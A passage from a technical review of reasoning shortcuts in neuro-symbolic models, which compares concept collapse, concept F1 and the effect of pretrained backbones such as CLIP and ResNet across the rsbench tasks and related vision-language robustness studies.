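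A model that learns its own rules may label a 3 as "7" without harm, provided that its rules treat "7" as a 3. Bortolotti and colleagues therefore found the best match between predicted and true values before scoring the concepts, so that consistent swaps would not lower the score. On plain addition, which has no shortcuts in this setting, a concept-bottleneck model (a concept extractor followed by a simple learned layer) reached a concept F1 of 0.99. On parity, the same type of model and most others scored poorly even after matching.

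| Model | Rules | Label F1 | Concept F1 | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | Given | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| DeepProbLog variant | Learned | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.80 |
| Concept-bottleneck model | Learned | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| Self-explaining network | Learned | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.01 |

A collapse of 0.80 means that the extractor used only two of its ten values. An extractor that outputs one value for odd digits and another for even ones would have a concept F1 of 0.067, almost exactly what the DeepProbLog variant scored. The self-explaining network, which has a more flexible rule layer and a decoder that reconstructs the input, hardly collapsed but still got about half of the concepts wrong. Bortolotti and colleagues attribute the lack of collapse to the flexible layer and not the reconstruction in their main text, but to both in their appendix.

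The tests compared four remedies on the concept-bottleneck model: a contrastive loss, reconstruction, a term that spreads predictions evenly over the concept values, and all three together. The number of digits and rules that received labels also varied, and results were averaged over five seeds. For the contrastive loss, each digit image was cropped to 20 pixels, enlarged, and altered with colour changes and blur. A 20-pixel crop keeps about half the area of a 28-pixel image, so it can cut off part of the digit.

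Labels for the digits improved every score. None of the label-free remedies, alone or combined, improved the concepts or the learned rules. Of these, only the contrastive loss consistently reduced collapse. Results on Clevr, a dataset of rendered objects, followed the same pattern. Bortolotti and colleagues plot these scores but don't tabulate them, so the size of the improvement is hard to state exactly.

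The matching step does not penalize swaps, so they cannot explain why the concepts failed to improve. If the contrastive loss had made the extractor keep all ten digits apart, the concept score would have been close to perfect, whichever name the extractor gave each digit. More likely, the extractor used more of its values, but not to represent digits. The table compares three hypothetical extractors for the parity task, with the contrastive loss computed for certain outputs, a temperature of 0.5 and many negatives.

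| What the ten values encode | Label accuracy | Contrastive loss | Collapse | Concept accuracy after matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even | 100% | −0.57 | 0.8 | 20% |
| Odd or even, plus five degrees of slant | 100% | −1.51 | 0 | 20% |
| The ten digits, in any order | 100% | −1.51 | 0 | 100% |

Training does not favor digits over slant if slant is unrelated to the digit and the augmentations preserve it. Separating images by slant instead of by odd or even lowers the collapse score without making any concept more accurate. Bortolotti and colleagues don't test this explanation, but it matches both of their findings. A confusion matrix for the contrastive runs would show whether it is right.

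It is less clear how far the result carries over to fixed rules. For one small version of the parity task, Bortolotti and colleagues count 63 shortcuts when the rules are fixed and about 111,000 wrong combinations of concepts and rules when the model learns both. But most of those combinations differ only in how the rules treat concept values that the extractor never outputs. Without these duplicates, about 127 remain, so learning the rules roughly doubles the number of distinct errors. Fixed rules also remove the freedom to rename digits, so a swap would count as an error again.

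### How much direct evidence there is

In their survey's table of remedies, Marconato and colleagues mark contrastive learning as not evaluated on any of the four groups of tasks. In the text, they nevertheless call it an effective strategy and expect it to work much like reconstruction.

Taken literally, the question marks for digit arithmetic and rendered scenes are out of date, because the 2025 experiments applied a contrastive loss to Clevr and to the parity task, a variant of digit addition. Several people worked on both publications, so they presumably knew of the earlier results. The most likely reason for the question marks is that the survey's table covers predictors with given rules, whereas the concept-bottleneck model learned its own. If so, the entries are defensible. If the 2025 results counted, both entries would have to be crosses, because a tick in the table means that a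 remedy prevents every shortcut.

A single mark per group can mislead. Reconstruction has a tick for digit arithmetic, but according to the same survey it cannot rule out swaps. It also brought no benefit on parity in 2025.

Direct evidence is limited. Among the studies described here, only the 2025 experiments applied a plain contrastive loss to a model that also had to answer through rules, and only for one type of model, with learned rules. Sansone and Manhaeve trained GEDI under a fixed addition rule, but neither GEDI nor the InfoGAN clustering used for Sudoku is a purely contrastive method.

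Two small experiments using DeepProbLog with fixed rules would fill much of the gap. The first is digit parity, where roughly 19.5 million ways of naming the digits fit the labels, but only 28,800 of them keep all ten digits apart. A contrastive loss that worked perfectly would rule out more than 99.8% of the possibilities, but if training picked one of the rest at random, it would name only one digit in ten correctly on average. The second is MNIST-Half, where every shortcut merges digits, so the same loss should recover all five. Success on MNIST-Half and failure on parity would match what these counts predict. Failure on both would point to the influence of features like slant, which the counts leave out.

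## Tests on object scenes and driving images

A small network can learn to read handwritten digits from scratch, so a pretrained backbone has little to add on digit tasks. Pretrained features should help most on rendered scenes and street photographs, which are much harder to learn from pixels. Each model needs separate scores for labels, concepts and collapse. A backbone that raises only the label score has made the answers easier to predict without tying the concepts to their intended meanings.

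### The tasks and what their rules leave open

Most available comparisons use rsbench, the benchmark suite that Bortolotti and colleagues released with their tool for counting shortcuts. The suite has eight tasks, all known to allow shortcuts, and four of them use images richer than digits.

In Kand-Logic, named after the painter Wassily Kandinsky, each input consists of three small pictures with three figures each. The figures are squares, triangles or circles in red, blue or yellow. The label is "yes" if the pictures share a pattern, such as each having three different colours or each having exactly two figures of the same shape.

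This rule depends only on which figures are alike, so it cannot determine which colour is red. The three colours can be consistently renamed in six ways, and so can the three shapes. Swapping colours with shapes also leaves every label unchanged, because the rule treats them the same way. That gives 6 × 6 × 2 = 72 readings that keep all the values distinct and fit every label, and only one of them is correct.

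CLE4EVR uses rendered scenes like those of CLEVR, with objects in ten shapes and ten colours. By default, the label is whether two objects match in both shape and colour. Any consistent renaming of the colours and shapes preserves which objects match, and there are 10! × 10!, or about 13 trillion, such renamings. Bortolotti and colleagues overlook these when they state that, if the data include all colours and shapes, the only shortcuts are those that give one object's properties to another.

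The other two tasks concern driving. BDD-OIA has 16,082 training photographs, each with human annotations for 21 concepts. SDD-OIA has the same concepts and rules, but its 6,820 training images are 3D scenes. Its generator picks the permitted actions, chooses concepts that lead to them, and then renders a matching image, so the concept labels are exact. Researchers can also change the rules, for instance to let an ambulance pass red lights.

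The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner, from 2019, answered questions about CLEVR scenes. It used a pretrained detector to locate the objects and learned what words such as "red" and "cube" mean from pairs of questions and answers. It worked very well, but its training signal was much richer than a yes-or-no label. The answer to "What colour is the cube?" is the name of a colour, so the answers ruled out most renamings. In CLE4EVR, the same detector could separate the objects, which would prevent a model from mixing up their properties, but the 13 trillion renamings would remain.

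### CLIP embeddings on three tasks

Bortolotti and colleagues trained five kinds of model on MNIST-EvenOdd, Kand-Logic and SDD-OIA, with ten random seeds for each. For one of them, they rescaled every image to 224 × 224 pixels, passed it through CLIP's frozen image encoder (a ViT-B/32), and trained a small network to predict the label from the saved embedding. This model had no rules, so it was not a neuro-symbolic predictor. The closest baseline is a convolutional network trained from random weights, also without rules. The table compares both with DeepProbLog, which had the rules.

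| Task | Model | Label F1 | Concept F1 | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-EvenOdd | Network from scratch | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.29 |
| | CLIP embeddings | 0.62 | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| | DeepProbLog, from scratch | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Kand-Logic | Network from scratch | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| | CLIP embeddings | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| | DeepProbLog, from scratch | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| SDD-OIA | Network from scratch | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
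| | CLIP embeddings | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| | DeepProbLog, ImageNet backbone | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.86 |

The CLIP embeddings did not improve the concept score on any task. They raised the label score from 0.72 to 0.99 on Kand-Logic. On the other two tasks, the label score changed little compared with the variation between runs. The standard deviation for the network trained from scratch was 0.38 on MNIST-EvenOdd and 0.18 on SDD-OIA. Collapse was lower with CLIP on Kand-Logic and SDD-OIA but higher on MNIST-EvenOdd.

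On Kand-Logic, the concept scores of 0.32 and 0.33 are about what guessing would give, because random choice among three equally common values has an F1 of 0.33 if the score treats shape and colour separately. The CLIP model thus appears to solve the task almost perfectly with no usable concepts, but the way Bortolotti and colleagues measured its concepts makes this conclusion unreliable.

### How the benchmark scores networks that have no concepts

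A neuro-symbolic predictor outputs its concepts, and one can compare them with the true ones. An ordinary network has no such output, so Bortolotti and colleagues used TCAV, a method for finding concepts inside trained networks. For each concept, TCAV fits a linear classifier, using concept labels, to the activations $h(x)$ of one of the network's last layers. The classifier's weights form a vector $v$ that points from "absent" towards "present". TCAV then computes

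$$\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial h(x)} \cdot v$$

where $f(x)$ is the network's output. The result is positive if moving the activations towards "present" would raise the output, and the benchmark then counts the concept as present.

This measures whether a concept raises the network's output, not whether the network detects the concept. Suppose a red triangle breaks the pattern in one Kand-Logic picture. The network may detect the colour perfectly, but more red would make "yes" less likely, so the product is negative and the benchmark records red as absent.

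Bortolotti and colleagues acknowledge that TCAV can underestimate concepts that a network has learned implicitly. They are less consistent about its effect on collapse, attributing part of both networks' low collapse to TCAV noise in the main text but warning in the appendix that TCAV can make collapse look worse than it is. The CLIP model's concept and collapse scores are therefore weak evidence in either direction. An ordinary linear probe on the saved embeddings would have been more informative, since it would show whether they contain shape and colour information that a concept classifier could use.

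The comparison cannot isolate the effect of pretraining either, because the two networks also differ in architecture, input resolution, tuned settings and which weights were trained. Resolution could matter considerably on SDD-OIA. The ViT-B/32 divides its input into a 7 × 7 grid of patches, so each patch covers about 67 × 55 pixels of the original 469 × 387 image, and a distant traffic light fills only a small part of one. The convolutional network received the image at full size. Only the limit on training length was the same, at 40 epochs for every model, with the best epoch chosen by label score on validation data.

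Another difference on Kand-Logic is that DeepProbLog received the figures one at a time, cut out with bounding boxes, while both networks received whole inputs. Its score of 0.25 therefore comes from training on labels with the objects already separated.

### Pretrained features under the rules

On SDD-OIA, DeepProbLog itself used a pretrained concept extractor, a ResNet-18 (a standard convolutional network) trained on ImageNet. Its collapse was still 0.86, the highest of any model in the table. Logic Tensor Networks, which trains with a fuzzy-logic score for how well predictions satisfy the rules, used the same backbone and had a collapse of 0.81 and a concept F1 of 0.46.

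ImageNet pretraining did not prevent collapse here. It is unknown whether pretraining reduced collapse, because Bortolotti and colleagues did not train the same predictors from random weights. DeepProbLog's concept score was slightly higher than CLIP's (0.49 against 0.43), but the two are hard to compare because they read DeepProbLog's concepts directly and used TCAV for the CLIP model.

They also tested the SDD-OIA models on 1,000 images under the ambulance rules. All the label scores fell.

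| Model | Usual rules | Ambulance rules |
|---|---|---|
| Network from scratch | 0.93 | 0.47 |
| CLIP embeddings | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| DeepProbLog | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.82 | 0.72 |

The CLIP model's score fell least, perhaps because pretraining made it less sensitive to unfamiliar scenes. That would be a real advantage, but it would not depend on having the right concepts. Neither of the first two models has explicit rules that a developer could replace, so their scores reflect how well the answers they had already learned suit the new images and labels. A neuro-symbolic predictor should do better here because a developer can replace its rules and keep its concepts. DeepProbLog's drop of 0.18 is what one would expect if its concepts were wrong.

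On Kand-Logic, Logic Tensor Networks were a rare case of a predictor that avoided collapse without learning the right concepts. Their collapse was 0.00 and their concept F1 was 0.35. The tuned version included an entropy term that rewards using all the concept values equally often, which probably prevented collapse.

The average concept score matches what choosing among the 72 renamings at random would give, but the variation between runs does not. Clean renamings would give some runs a perfect score and others zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.17, while the reported standard deviation is 0.04. The label F1 was also only 0.77. Most of these runs had probably learned muddled shape and colour concepts rather than a clean renaming.

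### Driving photographs and a pretrained detector

The BDD-OIA experiments in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, by Marconato and colleagues, come closer to how a developer would use a pretrained backbone. The experiments used the same kind of features as Yang and colleagues, 2,048 numbers per photograph from a Faster R-CNN detector and a layer of an earlier concept-based model. The detector had trained on everyday photographs with labelled boxes, then on driving images. The earlier model had presumably trained on concept labels, so the features may already reflect some concept supervision.

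The predictor received only those numbers. Its trainable part was a five-layer network with about 2.8 million weights, roughly 65 times as many as Yang and colleagues' linear layer. Because this network is so flexible, fixing the features does little to restrict the possible concept remappings.

The class names the detector had learned, such as "person" and "car", were also lost, because the head started from random weights and received a vector without those names.

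Marconato and colleagues trained each version ten times. The table gives mean F1 scores on the test set, out of 100.

| Training | Actions | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog, action labels only | 71.4 ± 0.1 | 39.4 ± 6.2 |
| With entropy term | 72.1 ± 0.1 | 48.1 ± 0.3 |
| With concept labels | 68.2 ± 0.2 | 60.5 ± 0.1 |
| With concept labels and entropy term | 68.3 ± 0.3 | 61.7 ± 0.1 |
| Concept labels only, rules applied afterwards | 64.8 ± 0.2 | 60.3 ± 0.1 |

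In the first row, ten runs on identical features reached almost the same action score, but their concept scores had a standard deviation of 6.2. The concepts the head learned depended largely on its random initialization, not just on the features.

With the same features and the same kind of head, concept labels raised the concept score by 21 points over the first row. The detector therefore cannot be the cause of this gap, because its features contained the information and the head did not learn to extract it from action labels. The rest of the gap to 100 is harder to explain. The features may lack some concepts, the annotations contain errors, and rare concepts are difficult to score well on.

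The entropy term recovered about nine of the 21 points without any concept labels and nearly removed the variation between runs. It also raised the action score slightly, but the concept score stayed well below that of the supervised versions.

The version in the last row has the lowest action score, though its concepts are about as good as those of the other supervised versions. Training on action labels, even with shortcuts, gives better actions than learning the concepts first and then applying the correct rules. Inaccurate concept labels in one part of the dataset may explain this result.

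### Which concepts stayed wrong

Marconato and colleagues publish confusion matrices for combinations of concepts, grouped by action, not for single concepts. The matrices show that the model merged all the combinations relevant to some actions, but not whether it mistook pedestrians for red lights. The rules permit that confusion, and the literature often uses it as an illustration, but it has not been measured in this model.

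Concept labels brought the predicted combinations much closer to the true ones for three of the four actions, but those for turning left stayed collapsed. Marconato and colleagues attribute this to the annotations. In many photographs labelled as allowing a left turn, annotators marked none of the concepts that could permit one, and every version of the model learned to predict that those concepts were absent.

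The published counts support this explanation. The dataset has 1,404 positive annotations for the three concepts that can permit a left turn (a left lane, a green light for the turn and traffic to follow), compared with 12,264 for their right-hand equivalents. "Left lane" has 154 and "right lane" has 6,081. Real streets don't differ that much between left and right. The same table lists 5,255 riders as a reason to stop but only 233 cars and 163 people, which looks like a mistake in the order of the rows.

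The concept score averages the F1 of all 21 concepts, so "left lane", with 154 positives, counts as much as "green light", with 7,805. A backbone that recognized green lights much better would barely change the average.

Even with perfect annotations, the rules would not determine the concepts. For complete data and an unrestricted head, Marconato and colleagues count $7^7 \cdot 280^{280} \cdot (7^7 \cdot 57^{57})^2$ remappings that fit the labels, or about 10⁹⁰³. In this formula, 280 concept combinations mean "stop", 7 allow a turn, and 57 forbid one. If pretrained features prevented every merger of concept combinations, each term $n^n$ would shrink to $n!$, and more than 10⁷²⁹ remappings would remain.

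A large shortcut problem remained even though the detector was trained on driving scenes and had classes close to several of the concepts in the rules. The detector may still have helped considerably, but the experiment doesn't show how much because it doesn't include a predictor trained on the raw photographs.

### Pretraining on a few labelled images

The largest concept gains in these tasks came from a different kind of pretraining. *Right for the Right Reasons* includes a baseline, separate from its prototype method, that first trains the backbone on a few images with concept labels and then trains the predictor under the rules. The baseline used one labelled image per concept value and more than 150 augmented copies for MNIST-EvenOdd and Kand-Logic, and 126 annotated photographs without augmentation for BDD-OIA. The table gives concept F1 and collapse for DeepProbLog.

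| Task | Concept F1, no pretraining | Concept F1, pretrained | Collapse, no pretraining | Collapse, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Kand-Logic | 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| BDD-OIA | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.85 |

On Kand-Logic, concept F1 rose from 0.22 to 0.90 for Logic Tensor Networks and from 0.20 to 0.90 for the Semantic Loss. The gain on MNIST-EvenOdd varied much more between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.28. There was no gain on BDD-OIA, where the prototype method itself did better but still reached a concept F1 of only 0.16.

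The BDD-OIA figures are far below the 39.4 out of 100 that Marconato and colleagues report for the same predictor without concept labels. The two experiments must differ in features, architecture or scoring, so rows are comparable only within each experiment.

This baseline uses a small amount of concept supervision and provides little evidence about CLIP or DINO. It does suggest that, on Kand-Logic, general-purpose features lack a link between each colour or shape and its name. Nine labelled figures supply this link, which the rules cannot do, and the concept score rises to 0.91.

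Another test in *Right for the Right Reasons* supports the same conclusion. With its prototype method, DeepProbLog scored 0.94 when every concept value had an example, 0.65 when one value had none and 0.42 when two had none. Bortolotti and colleagues' concept-bottleneck model, trained with 20 examples labelled for red, squares and circles, also had a higher concept F1 on Kand-Logic (0.59) than any of their other models. But its label F1 was only 0.36 because its linear final layer could not express the rule.

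### Frozen and fine-tuned backbones

Freezing the pretrained features can only shrink the set of remappings, while fine-tuning them can undo what pretraining provided. The experiments above include an example of each approach, but they differ in too many other ways to show which is better.

| Task | Backbone | During training under the rules | Concept F1 of DeepProbLog | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
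| BDD-OIA | Detector for driving scenes | Frozen, with a large head | 0.39 | High for some actions |
| SDD-OIA | ResNet-18 from ImageNet | Apparently fine-tuned | 0.49 | 0.86 |

Bortolotti and colleagues state that they trained all their models end to end, which suggests that the ResNet-18's weights changed during training. The higher score in the second row may come from cleaner labels or simpler images, and it isn't evidence for fine-tuning.

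*Right for the Right Reasons* trained DeepProbLog on BDD-OIA with a small, fixed set of photographs that had concept labels and a growing number that had only action labels. As more of the latter were added, concept F1 fell sharply and collapse increased. On MNIST-EvenOdd, backbones pretrained on the labelled images and then trained in this way gave unstable results that depended on the initial weights and the amount of additional data.

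Each extra photograph trained the network further to predict the action but added no information about the concepts. Full fine-tuning could have the same effect on a general-purpose backbone. Freezing the backbone would preserve its features but would not stop the head from merging concepts, as happened on BDD-OIA.

Neither of these experiments uses DINO or SigLIP, or trains the same backbone both ways. A clean test would compare three versions of one ViT: random weights with full training, pretrained and frozen, and pretrained and fine-tuned. All three would need the same rules, image resolution, head and number of training steps. A fourth run with concept labels would show the best concept score the architecture can reach. Kand-Logic and SDD-OIA would suit this test because both have exact concept labels.

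A large pretrained model can also handle perception without further training. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (2025) compares two training methods, Scallop and ISED, with what it calls neuro-symbolic prompting, in which the pretrained model extracts the concepts when prompted and a program applies the rules. Prompting came closer to specialised models trained under the rules as the pretrained model got larger, and in some cases it could replace them.

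This is relevant to shortcuts, although it doesn't test backbones. A model that never trains on the task's labels can't learn a shortcut from them. Its errors come from misreading the image or the prompt, and they would persist no matter how many labels the developer had.

### Why the gains are uneven

Several explanations could account for why pretraining raises the label score on one task, the concept score on another and neither on a third. The experiments can distinguish between some of them.

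**Missing names.** Features may separate the values of a concept without indicating which is which. This explanation fits Kand-Logic best. CLIP embeddings were enough to predict its labels almost perfectly, and one labelled figure for each value was enough to raise concept F1 for a predictor without pretraining. These results come from different models, so they don't show how well CLIP features would work when combined with the rules and the nine labels.

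*Right for the Right Reasons* attributes the strong effect of its labelled pretraining on Kand-Logic to the uniformity of the figures, since one red triangle looks much like another. Handwritten digits vary more, and street scenes vary far more than digits. The gains from labelled pretraining shrank in the same order, from large on Kand-Logic to moderate and unstable on MNIST-EvenOdd to none on BDD-OIA.

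Variety in appearance explains the difference in gains between MNIST-EvenOdd and Kand-Logic better than ambiguity in the rules does. The sums in MNIST-EvenOdd allow six consistent readings of the even digits and six of the odd ones, for a total of 36 (Marconato and colleagues give 49). Kand-Logic allows at least 72, so ambiguity would predict a smaller gain there, but its gain was larger. If variety in appearance is the reason, a backbone that already groups varied images of one concept should help most on BDD-OIA, where labelled pretraining failed, but this has not been tested.

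The features may not contain the concept at all. The supervised runs on BDD-OIA rule this out for much of the gap, because the head's concept F1 was 21 points higher on the same features when it had labels. Missing information could still explain the remaining errors. SDD-OIA has no comparable run with full concept supervision, so it is unclear from these results whether an ImageNet backbone loses small traffic lights or the training merges them.

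Wrong labels explain why turning left stayed collapsed on BDD-OIA, but not the results on SDD-OIA, where the generator supplies the labels and DeepProbLog still had a concept F1 of 0.49 and a collapse of 0.86.

Captions may act as weak concept labels during pretraining. If they do, the benefit should be largest for concepts that people often mention, such as pedestrians. Testing this would require comparing scores for each concept in models that use the rules, with and without caption pretraining. The rsbench runs don't allow this comparison because the CLIP model had no rules and used only CLIP's image encoder.

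## Confusions that pretrained models bring with them

A pretrained backbone can bring wrong concepts with it, besides lacking names for its features or missing information. A model trained on web photographs and captions learns which things tend to appear together and may treat two of them as nearly the same. In that case, a developer who adopts the backbone replaces one set of wrong concepts with another.

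### From confusion to shortcut

A confusion in the backbone becomes a reasoning shortcut when two things have similar features, the rules treat them alike, and nothing else in training separates them.

Pedestrians and red lights could meet all of these conditions. Both appear at crossings, so a backbone might give them similar features, and under the simplified driving rule either one means "stop". Suppose a concept classifier on such a backbone has two detectors that both fire whenever either object is present. The table shows the result for 100 invented scenes.

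| Scenes | What is there | "Red light" detector | "Pedestrian" detector | Decision | Wrong concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Both | Yes | Yes | Stop (correct) | None |
| 10 | Red light only | Yes | Yes | Stop (correct) | Pedestrian |
| 10 | Pedestrian only | Yes | Yes | Stop (correct) | Red light |
| 40 | Neither | No | No | Go (correct) | None |

Each detector is 90% accurate, with an F1 score of 0.91, and every decision is correct. But in each of the 20 scenes where only one object is present, one of the two concepts is wrong. The concept scores are fairly high only because the objects are usually both present or both absent. If each of the four combinations of present and absent objects had 25 scenes, each detector would be 75% accurate and every decision would still be correct.

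The labels fit other classifiers equally well, including one in which "red light" fires on either object and "pedestrian" never fires. The ambulance may pass a red light if nobody is on the road. It would wait needlessly in the ten scenes with only a red light if it used the detectors in the table, and would drive on in all 50 scenes with a pedestrian if it used the other classifier.

A low shortcut count can make such a backbone look better than it is. If the backbone gives a lone pedestrian and a lone red light identical features, the number of shortcuts under this rule falls from 26 to nine, but the classifier can no longer learn the intended remapping.

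The label loss corrects some confusions. Marconato and colleagues also use a version of the driving task that adds a third concept, a green light. The car may go only if there is a green light, no red light and no pedestrian. If the features made the pedestrian detector fire at green lights, the model would predict "stop" for every scene labelled "go", and training would teach it to tell pedestrians from green lights.

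Developers can therefore check in advance which confusions would survive. Takemura and colleagues showed that a task can be free of shortcuts only if no swap of two concept values turns one mapping that fits the labels into another that also fits. Pedestrians and red lights fail this test because the rule joins them with "or". A task that passes can still have shortcuts, but for any pair that fails, it is worth checking whether the backbone confuses the two.

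Training several predictors and comparing their concepts is less useful when they share a pretrained backbone, because they also share its confusions and may agree on the same wrong concepts.

### Backgrounds that stand in for objects

A backbone may recognise an object partly by its surroundings. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested CLIP for this in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, using photographs of 45 kinds of animal from iNaturalist, a website where people share wildlife sightings. They labelled the backgrounds by hand and, for each kind of animal, kept the photographs with the background on which one CLIP model was most accurate (7,174 in all) and those with the background on which it was least accurate (5,926).

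The model had to pick the animal from the 1,000 class names of ImageNet. It recognised 97.6% of the polar bears on snow but 70.9% of those on grass, and 87.8% of the vultures against the sky but 41.8% of those in trees. Across all the animals, its accuracy fell by 30 points, but this overstates the effect because Wang and colleagues had chosen the photographs based on that model's errors. Other models' accuracy fell less.

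| Model | Training data | Easy background | Hard background | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | 2 billion web images with captions | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 |
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | OpenAI's private dataset | 73.1% | 56.6% | 16.5 |
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | 2 billion filtered images with captions | 85.0% | 70.6% | 14.4 |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 (larger) | 2 billion filtered images with captions | 90.8% | 80.6% | 10.2 |
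| Classifier, ViT-B/16 | ImageNet labels | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 |

Better-filtered data and larger models reduced the drop, but adding more data of the same quality barely helped. A ViT-B/16 lost 20.9 points after training on 400 million pairs and 20.0 points with 2 billion.

Wang and colleagues conclude that ImageNet classifiers depend less on these backgrounds than CLIP does. The comparison favours the classifiers because a CLIP model's errors determined which photographs were used. The classifiers had also trained on labels for these animals, which is a form of concept supervision.

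Wang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for the effect. In their model, a class of +1 or −1 determines two features of each image. The object feature has mean +1 or −1 and standard deviation $\sigma_o$. The background feature has mean $+\mu$ or $-\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma_b$, and its sign matches the class with probability $p$. After training linear encoders with a simplified contrastive loss, the error rate on images with a mismatched background is, up to a term that vanishes with more data, at least

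$$1 - \Phi(\kappa), \qquad \kappa = \frac{\sigma_o^2 + 2 - 2\mu p}{\sqrt{(1+\sigma_o^2)^2\sigma_o^2 + (2\mu p - 1)^2\sigma_b^2}}$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With $\sigma_o = 1$, $\sigma_b = 0.5$, $\mu = 2$ and $p$ close to 1, $\kappa$ is −0.4, so the model gets at least 66% of these images wrong. A matching bound puts its accuracy at 98% or more when the background fits. The result requires a background that is a strong feature and almost always matches the class. Under those conditions, captions that name only the object lead the model to associate the background with the object's name.

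Naming the background in captions may not solve the problem. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on images where each object class usually had a particular background colour. Adding the colour to the captions made the model no more robust than ordinary fine-tuning with class labels.

Later work disputes how much of the gap in the animal test comes from backgrounds. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) isolated each animal from its background before classifying it, and the gaps for two large CLIP models trained on filtered data stayed at about 10 and 6 points. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes much of the drop to differences in viewpoint and scale and to confusion between similar animals.

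However, the background still has an effect when it is the only thing that changes, although the animal photographs probably overstate how much. The Waterbirds dataset shows the same birds against water and against land. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that OpenAI's CLIP recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water but 70.1% on land.

In tasks with driving rules, the same background can be evidence for several concepts. Red lights and pedestrians are both more common at junctions, so training on the label "stop" can lead the detector for either concept to respond partly to junctions.

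### Images that CLIP places close together

CLIP can also give visibly different pictures almost the same features. In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong and colleagues (2024) searched two large image collections for pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2. They wrote questions about the visible differences in 150 such pairs, such as whether a dog faces left or right. People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. Models that combine a vision encoder with a language model got credit for a pair only if both answers were right, so guessing would score 25%. Only GPT-4V and Gemini scored higher than that.

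A second test used captions, with 15 pairs of pictures for each of nine kinds of visual difference. A model had to match both pictures in a pair to their captions, so random guessing again gives 25%. The table shows the kinds that seem most relevant to driving rules.

| Difference between the pictures | CLIP, ViT-L/14 | SigLIP, ViT-SO/14 | CLIP on filtered data, ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence of a specific feature | 13.3% | 20.0% | 26.7% |
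| Position and relation | 13.3% | 20.0% | 26.7% |
| Orientation and direction | 13.3% | 26.7% | 20.0% |
| Colour and appearance | 53.3% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Average over all nine kinds | 19.3% | 37.8% | 39.3% |

Each pair accounts for 6.7 points, so small differences mean little. Still, every model did much better on colour than on presence, position or direction. This is encouraging for telling red lights from green ones, but not for recognising "left obstacle" or "left solid line".

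Tong and colleagues selected pairs that DINOv2 separates and CLIP doesn't. They did not look for pairs that DINOv2 confuses, so their results can't show that DINOv2 has fewer confusions overall.

Two images with a cosine similarity of 0.95 are harder to separate than less similar ones, but they can still be separated. If their feature vectors have length 1, the distance between them is $\sqrt{2 - 2 \times 0.95} = 0.32$, compared with 0.89 at a similarity of 0.6. For a linear detector to give one image a probability of 0.1 and the other 0.9, its raw scores for the two must differ by 4.4. This requires a weight vector of length at least 13.9 at the shorter distance, but only 4.9 at the longer one. Training on concept labels can produce such large weights. Under a rule that treats the two images alike, the label loss doesn't favor them, and the usual penalty on large weights discourages them.

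### Properties that move between objects

Rules about scenes often depend on which property belongs to which object, and image-text matching is poor at identifying this. In *When are Lemons Purple?*, Yamada, Tang and colleagues (2022) placed photographs of two different fruits or vegetables side by side and had CLIP choose the colour of one of them from five options. With a single object, CLIP chose correctly 92.9% of the time. With two, it chose the right colour 1.1% of the time and the other object's colour 93.2% of the time, for example choosing purple for a lemon shown with an aubergine.

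Yamada and colleagues attribute this to how CLIP compares a caption with an image. The word "lemon" already accounts for the lemon and its usual yellow, so adding "purple" improves the match by covering the aubergine as well. When they generated images of fruit in unusual colours, such as a red lemon beside a green aubergine, the effect disappeared. CLIP then chose between the two colours roughly at chance, picking the right one 43.6% of the time and the other object's 51.7% of the time.

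The bias hardly changed with the size of CLIP's image encoder. Models trained only to generate text from images showed much less of it, so the contrastive matching of whole images to whole captions seems largely responsible.

The bias is a risk for developers who initialise a concept classifier with CLIP's text vectors. In a scene with a green traffic light and a red car, the phrase "a red traffic light" may match the image well because the image contains a traffic light and something red. If the road is otherwise clear, the label is "go" and training corrects the mistake. If a pedestrian is also crossing, the label is "stop" whatever the light's colour, so the label loss doesn't penalise the false red light.

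CLIP's image features contain much more information than its matching of images to captions reveals. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, first confirmed the matching failure by giving CLIP a rendered scene and two captions, one correct and one with the colours swapped. CLIP chose the correct caption 56% of the time on CLEVR and 50% of the time on a set of animal scenes.

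Koishigarina and colleagues then froze the image encoder and trained a linear probe for each object to predict its colour from the image vector. On CLEVR scenes with two objects, the probes were right 96% of the time, compared with 12% for guessing among eight colours. The test scenes contained only combinations of colour and object absent from training, so the probes could not have memorised them. As a control, the researchers trained encoders to detect every colour without connecting colours to objects. Probes on those image vectors reached only 66%.

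Probe accuracy fell from about 90% with two objects to about 60% in crowded scenes, which is still far above chance. Another test was to detect whether a scene of green spheres and red cubes also contained one red sphere. A linear classifier on CLIP's image vectors was more than 80% accurate with up to 35 objects, while matching images to captions did no better than chance. CLIP's image vectors therefore encode which colour belongs to which object, but comparing them with a caption doesn't recover this.

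### What a labelled probe can recover

These results support a strong defense of pretrained features, because many of the errors come from zero-shot matching, which a neuro-symbolic predictor doesn't have to use. It places its own classifier on the features, and a simple classifier can often find what matching misses.

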